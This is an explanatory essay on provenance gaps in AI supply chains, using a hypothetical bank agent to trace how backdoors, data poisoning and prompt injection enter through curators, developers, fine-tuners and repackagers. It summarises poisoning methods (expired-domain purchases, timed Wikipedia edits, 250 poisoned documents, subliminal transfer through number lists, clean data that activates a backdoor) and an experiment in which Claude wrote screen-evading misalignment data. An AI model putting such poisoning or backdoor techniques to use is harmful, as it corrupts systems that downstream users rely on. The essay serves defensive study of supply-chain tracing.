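# Provenance gaps in multi-party AI pipelines and the tracing of malicious influence across organisations

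## What provenance means and where an AI pipeline crosses organisations

Provenance is the record of where something came from, who handled it and what they did to it. For data, the usual starting point is the World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-Overview* (2013). It defines provenance as information about the people, activities and other entities involved in making a thing, which others can use to judge whether the thing is reliable. Security engineers want a narrower definition. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting software against tampering, defines provenance as *verifiable* information about where, when and how someone produced an artefact. An artefact is anything that passes along a pipeline, such as a dataset, model file, prompt template or tool description.

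AI systems rarely have one maker. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 news reports, press releases and company blogs to map a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund, own or work with one another. An organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that the other's AI work depends on; the receiver is downstream. The same firm can be upstream in one deal and downstream in another, and some paths loop, as when a developer improves its model with data from its customers' users. Public documents leave out private deals, so the real network is larger. The network also links organisations rather than files, so it can show that a bank buys from a vendor, but not which model file the bank received or what the vendor made it from.

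### One chain, five organisations

In a hypothetical chain, a curator crawls the web, filters the pages and publishes a text dataset. A developer uses the dataset to train a base model, which others can build on. A fine-tuning firm trains the base model further on customer-service dialogues, producing a derivative, a model made from another model. A repackager quantises the derivative, storing its numbers at lower precision so that it takes less computing power to run, and uploads the result to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets. A bank downloads the file and runs it as an agent, a program in which the model can act through tools. Outside companies operate some of those tools, including one that looks up suppliers' invoices.

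| Handover | What passes | What the receiver can inspect | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator to developer | Text files and a description of the filters | Every document, in principle | The pages the filter removed; the state of each website on the day of the crawl |
| Developer to fine-tuning firm | Model weights and documentation | The files, and the model's answers to tests | Training data, logs, rejected versions |
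| Fine-tuning firm to repackager | The derivative's weights | The files, its answers, and the base model's name if the firm gives it | The dialogues and whoever wrote them |
| Repackager to bank | A smaller file, often under nearly the same name | The file and its answers | The full-precision original; the conversion software and settings |
| Tool operators to the bank's agent | Tool descriptions, then fresh text at every call | The text that arrives | Who wrote the text, and what the operator changed since yesterday |

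The bank is accountable to its customers for what the agent does, but it sees the least of the pipeline. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper from the firm Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), describes real adopters in the same position. They may have little or no view of how a bought-in model was developed, what data it relies on or how its supplier updates it. The white paper uses the term "grey zones" for places where control and accountability fragment, often at the boundary between organisations. It also reports that 78% of workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey behind the workshop had only 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the figure describes the participants rather than the industry as a whole.

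Suppose the bank's agent approves a payment to an unknown account whenever an invoice contains a certain odd phrase. This looks like malicious influence, meaning an effect on a system's behaviour that someone planted through data, weights, code or instructions. It may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Someone could have put it there by poisoning, which means planting training data meant to change how a model behaves. Plexal and GCSCC trace such a backdoor through the original training data, through a base model that was already compromised when its users downloaded it, and through the fine-tuning data. On the fine-tuning route, the model may have passed its safety checks before the poisoned data is introduced. The phrase could also be part of a prompt injection, which would look the same to the bank as any of these backdoors.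 A prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. If that is what happened, there is no backdoor, the culprit is whoever wrote the invoice, and all five organisations' files are clean.

### The lineage graph

To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of what came from what. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) provides the vocabulary for one. It defines a transformation as a software process that produces one or more output artefacts from one or more input artefacts. A lineage graph has artefacts as its points and transformations as its arrows. In the example, arrows run from web pages to dataset, from dataset to base model, and on through the derivative and the quantised file to the running agent. Other arrows bring in the dialogues at fine-tuning, and the bank's own prompt and the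 tool descriptions at the end.

Backward tracing starts from an observed harm and follows the arrows in reverse to every ancestor, while forward tracing starts from a known bad source and follows the arrows to everything it reached. Cesarano and Monperrus call a system traceable only if someone can list and verify every ancestor and every descendant.

Backward tracing depends on each firm having recorded its inputs, whereas forward tracing depends on knowing who took a copy, which the publisher of a freely downloadable file mostly doesn't know. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LAION-5B, a set of five billion image-text pairs that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over a thousand validated instances of child sexual abuse material in it, and recommended that developers retire the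 models trained on it where feasible. No software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could list the ones to retire.

*OpenDataArena* (2025) presents a partial graph, which covers only the datasets that developers use after a model's initial training. Software agents start from recent datasets and work back through their ancestors, dropping any relation they cannot support with evidence. Cesarano and Monperrus want their graph to cover much more, including decisions. For example, if the fine-tuning firm made five candidate models and shipped the one that scored best on a safety test, the test and its pass mark are part of the reason the bank has this model.

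### Four questions that people run together

The bank's security team will probably begin its investigation by checking whether it has the right file. The team computes a hash, a short fingerprint derived from the file's contents, and compares it with the one on the repackager's page. A match means the bank is running the same file the repackager posted, but it isn't evidence that the file was safe.

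A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a key vouched for exactly these files. It can establish who published them, as long as nobody has stolen the key.

Establishing how the publisher made the file is harder still. An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, such as how or from what it was made, and an AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Both are only as reliable as the party that writes them. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and uses it to produce a backdoored model with valid records. SLSA explicitly excludes organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, and an artefact's SLSA level is independent of the levels of its dependencies. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a 2026 literature review,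 finds that cryptographic lineage helps to establish that artefacts are intact but does not capture what the processing steps mean or how they relate to each other. Researchers in medicine and other safety-critical fields have therefore added searchable graphs that link datasets and processing steps to the people who approved them.

Provenance records alone do not show whether a given input caused the harm. Even with perfect records from all five organisations, the bank would have a complete list of possible sources, running to billions of web pages, without knowing which was responsible. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given model output, but it needs experiments or mathematics in addition to the records. The bank could also show by repeated trials that the odd phrase triggers the payment and still not know who arranged it.

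In practice, people treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. A buyer who hears that a vendor's models are signed may conclude that they are safe, when the signature only shows who published them.

### Why ordinary software is easier to trace

One of two advantages ordinary software has here is that people can repeat the work. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. A stranger can then recompile a program, compare hashes, and treat a mismatch as a warning that something went wrong between source and product. Debian, a free operating system, now enforces reproducibility. According to its *bits from the release team* (2026), its migration software has begun to block new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing ones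 that have stopped being reproducible. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, conceded that there would be exceptions.

The other advantage is that software declares what it depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus used this to measure the code around a typical AI system. They had a language model propose open-source projects for each role in the pipeline, and kept the 48 whose production use they could document from a primary source. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included. The projects contain about 83 million lines of code and the packages add 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of roughly 392 million. The true total is higher because the count omits the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components.

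The number is alarming, but it describes the better-documented part of the system. Package managers could produce it because every project lists its packages in a file. The count excludes the ancestors of a model's weights, which package managers cannot track. These files also omit what Cesarano and Monperrus call behavioural couplings. For example, a search index works only with the model that encoded its documents, and a prompt template is written for answers in a certain format. If one side changes, the system keeps running but its answers get worse.

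Models usually lack the first advantage too. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding 100 to that gives 101. Graphics processors add up enormous numbers of partial results in whatever order they finish, and the tiny differences compound over millions of training steps. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for software used to train many models, warns that identical results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms, even from the same random seed.

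Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, calls full reproducibility "difficult but not impossible". That seems right, and Cesarano and Monperrus's conclusion that training is inherently non-reproducible is too strong. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) how it built deterministic training software for a frontier model with what it calls minimal overhead. For instance, the software gives each processor unit its own buffer and then sums the buffers in a fixed order. Determinism has slowed other software more, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed for an earlier rewrite of software that runs models rather than trains them.

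A deterministic run does not help the bank much, though, because an outsider repeating it would need everything on Hatta's list of what determines a model: the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software versions and the hardware. The outsider would also need the money, and Hatta thinks it pointless at 2026 prices to demand that most actors repeat the training of a trillion-parameter model. So a deterministic run is mainly a check the developer can make on itself. Other steps are easier to repeat. Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking preprocessing, file conversion and quantisation by hash, and using signed statements only for training. In the example, anyone with the fine-tuning firm's files and the repackager's software and settings could redo the quantisation and check whether the result is the same file.

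A model's parents are also harder to trace than a program's, because models often lack a list of them. Cesarano and Monperrus describe software as having one parent per product, which seems inconsistent with their own count of 11,508 packages. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, gives the new model two parents, the teacher model and the set of examples. Merging averages the weights of several models and makes all of them parents. If the fine-tuning firm had another company's model write its customer-service dialogues, that model is an ancestor of the bank's agent, but the weight file doesn't record this.

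No one can recover a product's history just by inspecting it. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, whose behaviour a person can work out from their contents, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour depends on learned weights and does not show on inspection. A malicious instruction in a script is a line that a reviewer might find, but in a model it is a slight shift across a great many weights, which every legitimate round of training also changes.

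### What the odds look like

Since nobody can reconstruct the history from the model, an investigation depends on the records each organisation made at the time. Suppose each of the five keeps usable records with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so about two investigations in three would find records missing from at least one organisation. A shorter trace is more likely to succeed. If the backdoor was inserted at fine-tuning, an investigator working back from the bank needs records from only three firms, and the chance that all three have them is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

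That calculation assumes the firms keep or lose records independently. Without that assumption, and with each firm still at 0.8, the chance of a full chain can be anywhere from 0, if exactly one firm fails in every case, to 0.8, if all five always fail together. Firms that share a logging product or answer to the same regulator will tend to keep or lose records together, which raises the chance. Attackers lower it, because someone who wants to plant a backdoor will look for the firm with the worst records or destroy the records afterwards. The 0.8 is therefore too high in the cases that matter most to an investigator.

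The calculation also accounts for each organisation's archive but not for whether records can be matched between archives. The bank files the model under the repackager's name for it, while the fine-tuning firm uses an internal run number. SLSA treats use inside a single organisation as the easiest case because no trust has to cross a boundary. This chain has four boundaries, not counting the tools. If the records on either side of each boundary match with probability 0.9, again independently, the chance of an unbroken trail from bank to curator drops from 0.33 to about 0.21.

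## How the origin of training data is lost

A web page has an address, a date and an owner. By the time a language model trains on it, it is usually just text with none of these attached, because training needs only the words. Developers could have kept most of this information. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group, lists what a manifest of training data should contain: each source's exact version and point of origin, hashes of the contents, token counts (a token is a word or piece of a word), and any processing applied to the raw data. Storage is only a minor obstacle. A 32-byte hash and an 80-character address take 112 bytes per document, so ten billion documents would need about 1.1 terabytes, far less than the text itself.

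### One page from crawl to model

Suppose the odd phrase that makes the bank's agent pay an unknown account came from a page on a small bookkeeping website, where someone had planted it.

The curator's crawler fetches the page and saves it. WARC, the usual file format for web archives, has fields for the address, the time of the fetch and a hash of what the server sent back, so the record of origin is most complete at this stage. But it already lacks the name of the person who added the phrase. Only the website's own edit history, if it has one, could show that. Anything the curator doesn't record at this point is probably lost. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, an outside source can change its content without any new version number reaching the people who use it.

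Next, filtering software strips out menus and code and discards pages that look like spam. The cleaned text has a different hash from the archived page, so nobody can match the two unless the curator stores the archive's record number with the cleaned text, which is easy to do. Curators also tend to delete the rejected pages. If the same person planted the phrase on fifty other pages and the filter caught them all, those pages would have been the best evidence of a campaign.

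Deduplication can lead an investigator to the wrong website. If eleven other websites had copied the bookkeeping page, the curator's software would keep one of the twelve versions without regard to who wrote it. The address it kept might belong to a site that had innocently copied the page. Keeping all twelve addresses and their fetch times would take very little storage, although the page fetched first is not always the original.

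The developer then mixes this dataset with others. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a mix that is 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums. These are shares of the text used in training, which can differ from shares of the stored text. If forums supply 1% of the stored text and 5% of the mix, training uses each forum page about five times as often as it would if the mix matched the stored text. The training software also cuts documents into blocks and shuffles them. Usually no record remains of which documents the model was trained on, how often and in what order. A developer could rebuild that record from a frozen copy of the data, the mixture weights and the random seed. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS can freeze a dataset in a given state.

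At the fine-tuning firm, contractors write or rank answers to questions based on the page. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the result depends on the version of the labelling instructions, the pool of workers and the rule for settling disagreements. If the published dataset holds only the winning answer, an investigator cannot see that one worker kept voting for strange payments. The firm could record a number for each worker and leave the names with the labelling company, which would protect the workers' privacy while keeping each vote traceable to the worker who cast it.

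Developers also have models rewrite web pages in other forms, such as textbook passages or questions and answers. The new text may share almost no phrases with the page, so neither a hash nor a search for copied passages will connect them. The program that requests the rewrite could save the page's number with the model's name and the prompt. If it sent a dozen pages at once, that record would show which pages the model received but not which ones it used.

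A decent log would have prevented each of the losses described so far, but it can't prevent the loss that distillation causes. The student model trains on answers from a teacher model that was trained on the page, and the teacher's weights hold no record of which pages shaped which answer. The student's developer can record the teacher's exact version and the prompts, but tracing the data any further requires the teacher's own records, which another company may hold.

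### Why a list of web addresses does not fix the content

Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. This saves storage and reduces copyright and privacy problems. It also means that two firms can download the same dataset a year apart and get different images under the same captions.

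Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how cheaply an attacker could poison a dataset by buying expired domains. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. In 2022 they looked up every domain in ten datasets, counted those that had expired, and checked which were for sale. They later added some newer datasets.

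| Dataset | Released | Data on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Yes, but most download scripts ignored them |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | Added after the warning |
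| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | Only a looser kind that attackers can fool |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | None |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. When Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, the attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and even on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

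Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack, but it would be hard to notice among the ordinary changes that websites make. In the same search, they compared LAION-400M as first released with a download from about five months later, and found that 175 million images had changed, on 4.1 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. Nearly all of these changes were presumably routine.

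Even a dataset that stores its content can capture a page at the wrong moment. Developers who train on Wikipedia use its official snapshots, since the site forbids them to crawl the live pages. The snapshot software visits articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. A malicious edit made just before the snapshot therefore has a good chance of staying in it permanently, even if editors soon revert the live page. Without editing any articles, the researchers estimated from past records that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They conceded that blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.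 An investigator who later checks the live page would see no sign of the edit, because only the edit history shows what the page said when the snapshot was taken.

Some publishers have since fixed the first problem. CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets now come with image hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, that discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the expired-domain attack, but it also discards many images that were changed for other reasons. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict check would therefore discard almost two-thirds of the images still online, mostly because someone had resized or re-saved them. The check also can't detect images that were poisoned before their hashes were computed.

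The researchers proposed that Wikipedia snapshots copy articles in random order. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, a badly timed malicious edit would be reverted before its article was copied in about 90% of cases (1 − 2.5/24). They also proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

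### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the percentage of training data an attacker controls hardly affects whether poisoning a language model succeeds (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer, since 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

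The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all at the two smallest sizes, got either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to create a crude backdoor, which should make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured success by how much the trigger increased the text's perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text.

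The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern appeared in an attack that made an existing model switch from English to German, and in a fine-tuning attack that used a backdoor to make a model comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuning attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

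The 250-page result is for a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure. Subtler behaviour, such as an agent approving a payment, may take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the German experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The number of pages needed was near-constant across the models they tested, but the largest had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading models in 2026. Whether the pattern holds for larger models is a guess.

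If 250 poisoned documents are still enough to affect larger models, finding the source gets harder as models grow. Assuming clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 155 million documents, of which one in 620,000 was poisoned. An auditor who reads a random fraction f of the documents has a chance of roughly 1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁰ of seeing at least one of the 250. For a 95% chance, f has to be about 1.2%, which is 1.9 million documents for this model and over 100 million for a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. The auditor also has to recognise the poisoned document when reading it.

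An investigator can't rule out small suppliers either. A supplier of one ten-thousandth of the 13-billion-parameter model's documents would have contributed about 15,500 of them, sixty times the 250 the attack needed. If those 250 came from one website or contractor, the discarded addresses and worker numbers could have been used to group them by source. Without those records, the documents look unrelated. An attacker could also defeat the sorting by spreading them over 250 websites, but that would take much more work.

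### Influence without recognisable content

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes how one model can pass a preference to another through training data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said cats. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model. No auditor could have flagged the lists by reading them, because nothing in them was about cats.

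Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect peaked at certain add-on sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before the user's question. One model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the prompt was the same in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when the test left the prompt out.

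The evidence suggests that the channel exists but is unreliable, so calling it an artifact goes too far. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a trait could also pass through number lists when they trained all of a model's weights, although in most of those runs it faded again as training went on. Even a weakness confined to LoRA would affect the many firms that use it for fine-tuning.

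If the fine-tuning firm bought its customer-service dialogues from a company that generated them with a model, the firm cannot tell whether they are harmless just by reading them. It needs to know which model wrote them and whether that model shares a base model with the firm's own. This information is lost when generated text is sold as a plain file.

Screening has a related weakness, because a record that a dataset "passed screening" shows only that one version of one screen did not flag it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude model write data intended to make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would act in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a screen similar to one Anthropic uses on its own training data. After enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly with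 fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the screen as an outside attacker usually can't, and the screen is only one of several defences. A screening record should name the version used, so that someone can later run the data through a better one.

The November 2026 study by Clarke and colleagues undermines the idea that a dataset is harmful or harmless in itself, because adding clean data activated a backdoor. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

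Their explanation is a familiar one from statistics. In the poisoned lists two things always occur together, the number task and the name Michael, so the student cannot tell which one goes with German. It mostly credits the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves Michael as the explanation. A doctor reasons the same way about patients who all ate shellfish and took a new drug before getting a rash: a thousand people who ate the shellfish and stayed well point to the drug. Clarke and colleagues put this into a formula for L, the fraction of the trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

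L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated documents (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the closeness of these results to the measured 0% and 72% is not evidence for the formula. The formula also does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without any clean data.

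The effect was weaker for more important behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. With clean examples mixed in, the figure was 15.7%. In almost all their experiments, they fine-tuned two small open models on data they had built for the purpose, so it is unknown whether this happens when large models are trained.

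A backdoor can depend on poisoned data from one supplier being combined with clean data from another. An auditor could test the poisoned data alone, find nothing and approve it. The supplier of the clean data did nothing wrong, even though the backdoor would not exist without its data. This dependence is also a difficulty for methods that score training examples one at a time. Two models trained on the same poisoned dataset can also turn out differently, depending on what other data was used. An investigator therefore needs a record of all the data used in each training run, with the proportions, and not just a list of approved datasets.

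Clarke and colleagues suggest removing tags and templates that identify the source before mixing datasets, since a model could learn to treat such a tag as a trigger. They haven't tested this, and it conflicts with labelling data by origin. If they are right, the origin should be recorded in a separate file, linked to each document by a number that the model never reads.

### LAION-5B and the models nobody could list

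Stanford researchers confirmed that 1,008 entries in LAION-5B, about one in five million, pointed to illegal images. Finding where those images had gone was difficult. LAION-5B was a list of web addresses, so the images themselves were on other people's websites and on the disks of everyone who had downloaded them.

LAION, the non-profit that published the list, withdrew it in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. Because every entry still included its web address, anyone with the old list could compare the two versions and delete the same links, even if LAION didn't know about their copy.

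The models had no such list. Removing a link does not change a model that has already trained on the picture. Around the time of the cleaned release, the company Runway took down its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, but people who had downloaded it kept their copies. Runway described the removal as routine retirement of old research models.

Download records would not have been much help in listing the affected models. Carlini and colleagues could count downloads of LAION's datasets only because they had bought several expired domains from each dataset and watched for a single internet address requesting pictures from all of that dataset's domains. They counted at least seven downloads a month for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Most of the requests to their domains appeared to come from a 2020 version of the Firefox browser, because the download tool img2dataset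 identifies itself that way. A website owner looking at the logs would have seen an old browser and had no reason to think of AI training.

Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the largest datasets whole and mostly used them as a source for smaller ones, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. A developer could train on LAION-Aesthetics and disclose that without ever mentioning LAION-5B. To trace the 1,008 images to a product in use, an investigator would need publishers to name the smaller dataset's parent, the dataset used to train the model, which many never disclose, and the model from which each later model was made.

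## How a model's ancestry is lost and how outsiders can test for it

An investigator who knows that a model was trained on bad data still has to find the models other people made from it. On Hugging Face, the obvious place to look is the "base model" field, which uploaders fill in themselves or leave blank. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025 for their licence audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. Only 29.6% of the models named a base model, and 7.1% declared any training dataset. Every model has training data, so about 93% of the listings left it out. The base-model figure is harder to interpret, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to name.

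Copyright notices could have served as a backup. Permissive licences let anyone reuse a work if they keep its notice, which identifies whose work it was. Jewitt and colleagues looked further down the chain for the notices of the few datasets and models that came with complete licence files. They found the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 models trained on such data, and the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases where an application used such a model.

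### What a derivative inherits

| Change | What the new model inherits | Record that usually survives | Does a planted behaviour carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, which new training then shifts | Architecture settings; the parent's name if the uploader gives it | Often, though new training can weaken or erase it |
| Merging | A mixture of several parents' weights | Architecture settings; sometimes a list of parents | Possibly, in diluted form |
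| Quantisation | Nearly the same weights, rounded | Architecture and rounding settings; often most of the name | Usually |
| Distillation | The teacher's answers, but not its weights | Whatever the student's developer writes down | Possibly, and not only when the answers show it |
| Renaming | Everything | The file's hash, until someone re-saves the file | Yes |
| Serving behind an interface | Everything | Only what the provider says | Yes, unless the provider filters it out |

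Fine-tuning with LoRA produces an add-on that does nothing without its base model, so anyone who publishes the add-on separately has to say which model it fits. Once someone merges the add-on into the base model's weights and saves the result as a single file, the new model runs on its own and users no longer need to know which model it came from.

Merging dilutes what each parent contributes. Suppose someone equally averages the weights of two models from the same base, one of which has a backdoor planted as a weight change Δ. The result contains Δ/2, and after two more rounds of equal merging with clean models it contains Δ/8. The backdoor may stop working at some point, though there is no general rule for when, and the poisoned model is still an ancestor even if it does.

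Quantisation changes each weight only slightly. If the stored values go up in steps of 0.05, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.35. Most behaviour survives this rounding, and a backdoor probably does too. An attacker could also prepare a model that misbehaves only after rounding, so the full-precision original could pass a test even though the smaller file that the bank runs is unsafe.

In the strict sense of distillation, the student starts from random weights, but on model hubs people more often fine-tune an existing base model on a stronger model's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) includes "mistral7b-distilled-from-deepseek-r1-qwen32b" among its test models. Judging by the name, its weights came from Mistral, and it was fine-tuned on answers from a Qwen model that had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1. It therefore has one line of descent through weights and another through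 text. Names are rarely this informative. Another model in the same collection, "oxy-1-small", is a fine-tune of Qwen-2.5-14B, but its name doesn't indicate that.

The most durable record is the configuration file, which lists details such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Common software can't load a model without it, so uploaders rarely leave it out. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left empty more than half of the fields for licence and reuse method, which is how someone made a model from its parent, for example by quantising it. The researchers trained classifiers to guess the missing entries from the names of the settings in the configuration file and the tags on the model's page. This raised the number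 of chains whose reuse methods they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788. However, they already knew which model was whose parent, and the classifiers supplied only the method. The new entries are also guesses, and an uploader could make them wrong by editing the file.

### How far back people look

Disclosure has been getting worse. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Over the same years, intermediaries emerged that quantise, adapt and repackage other developers' models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those published by lmstudio-community received 16.4% of downloads, the largest share of any publisher. Lmstudio-community is known for repackaging other people's models, much like the repackager in the bank's chain.

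*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. In the bank's case, most of the people surveyed would have stopped at the fine-tuning firm's model and never reached the base model. Respondents also complained that some base models had no documentation, so tracing a model back to them would not have helped.

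Software that traces a model's ancestry can look better than it is when researchers test it on well-documented models. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) examined a benchmark in which programs predict a derivative's base model. Reading the derivative's model card, the page that describes it, worked nearly as well as the best published method, because the cards already name the base model. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a method would work on a model whose uploader had left the name out.

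### Flagged models and their descendants

Tracing forward from known bad models runs into the same gaps. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in the firm Protect AI's database of security warnings. They searched public code and found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 repositories. They also found 419 models that others had fine-tuned from the flagged ones.

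The database covers files that could run hidden code when someone loads them, suspicious changes to a model's architecture, and unsafe operations while the model runs. Most of the flags concern unsafe files and don't prove an attack. One flagged sentiment classifier, with over 655,000 downloads, uses a file format that allows code to run on loading, which is a weakness even if nobody has exploited it. A mention of a model in public code also doesn't show that anyone runs it.

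The figure of 419 is probably too low. Nguyen and colleagues found the derivatives through the base-model field, so they missed any whose uploader had left that field blank. They also found 24 fine-tunes of the sentiment classifier, some of which had inherited the unsafe format.

An unsafe file and a learned backdoor are inherited in different ways. Re-saving the weights in a safer format removes the risk from the file but keeps everything the model learned, so the new file would pass a scan for unsafe formats with its backdoor intact. An investigator therefore can't use a family tree of flagged files to determine which models share a planted behaviour.

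### The same name, a different file

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories, about one in 650,000, from two sources. By the following day, the five had 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the number of victims is unknown, as Düzgün acknowledges. The rate of one in 650,000 is a minimum because the scan looked only for particular kinds of tampering.

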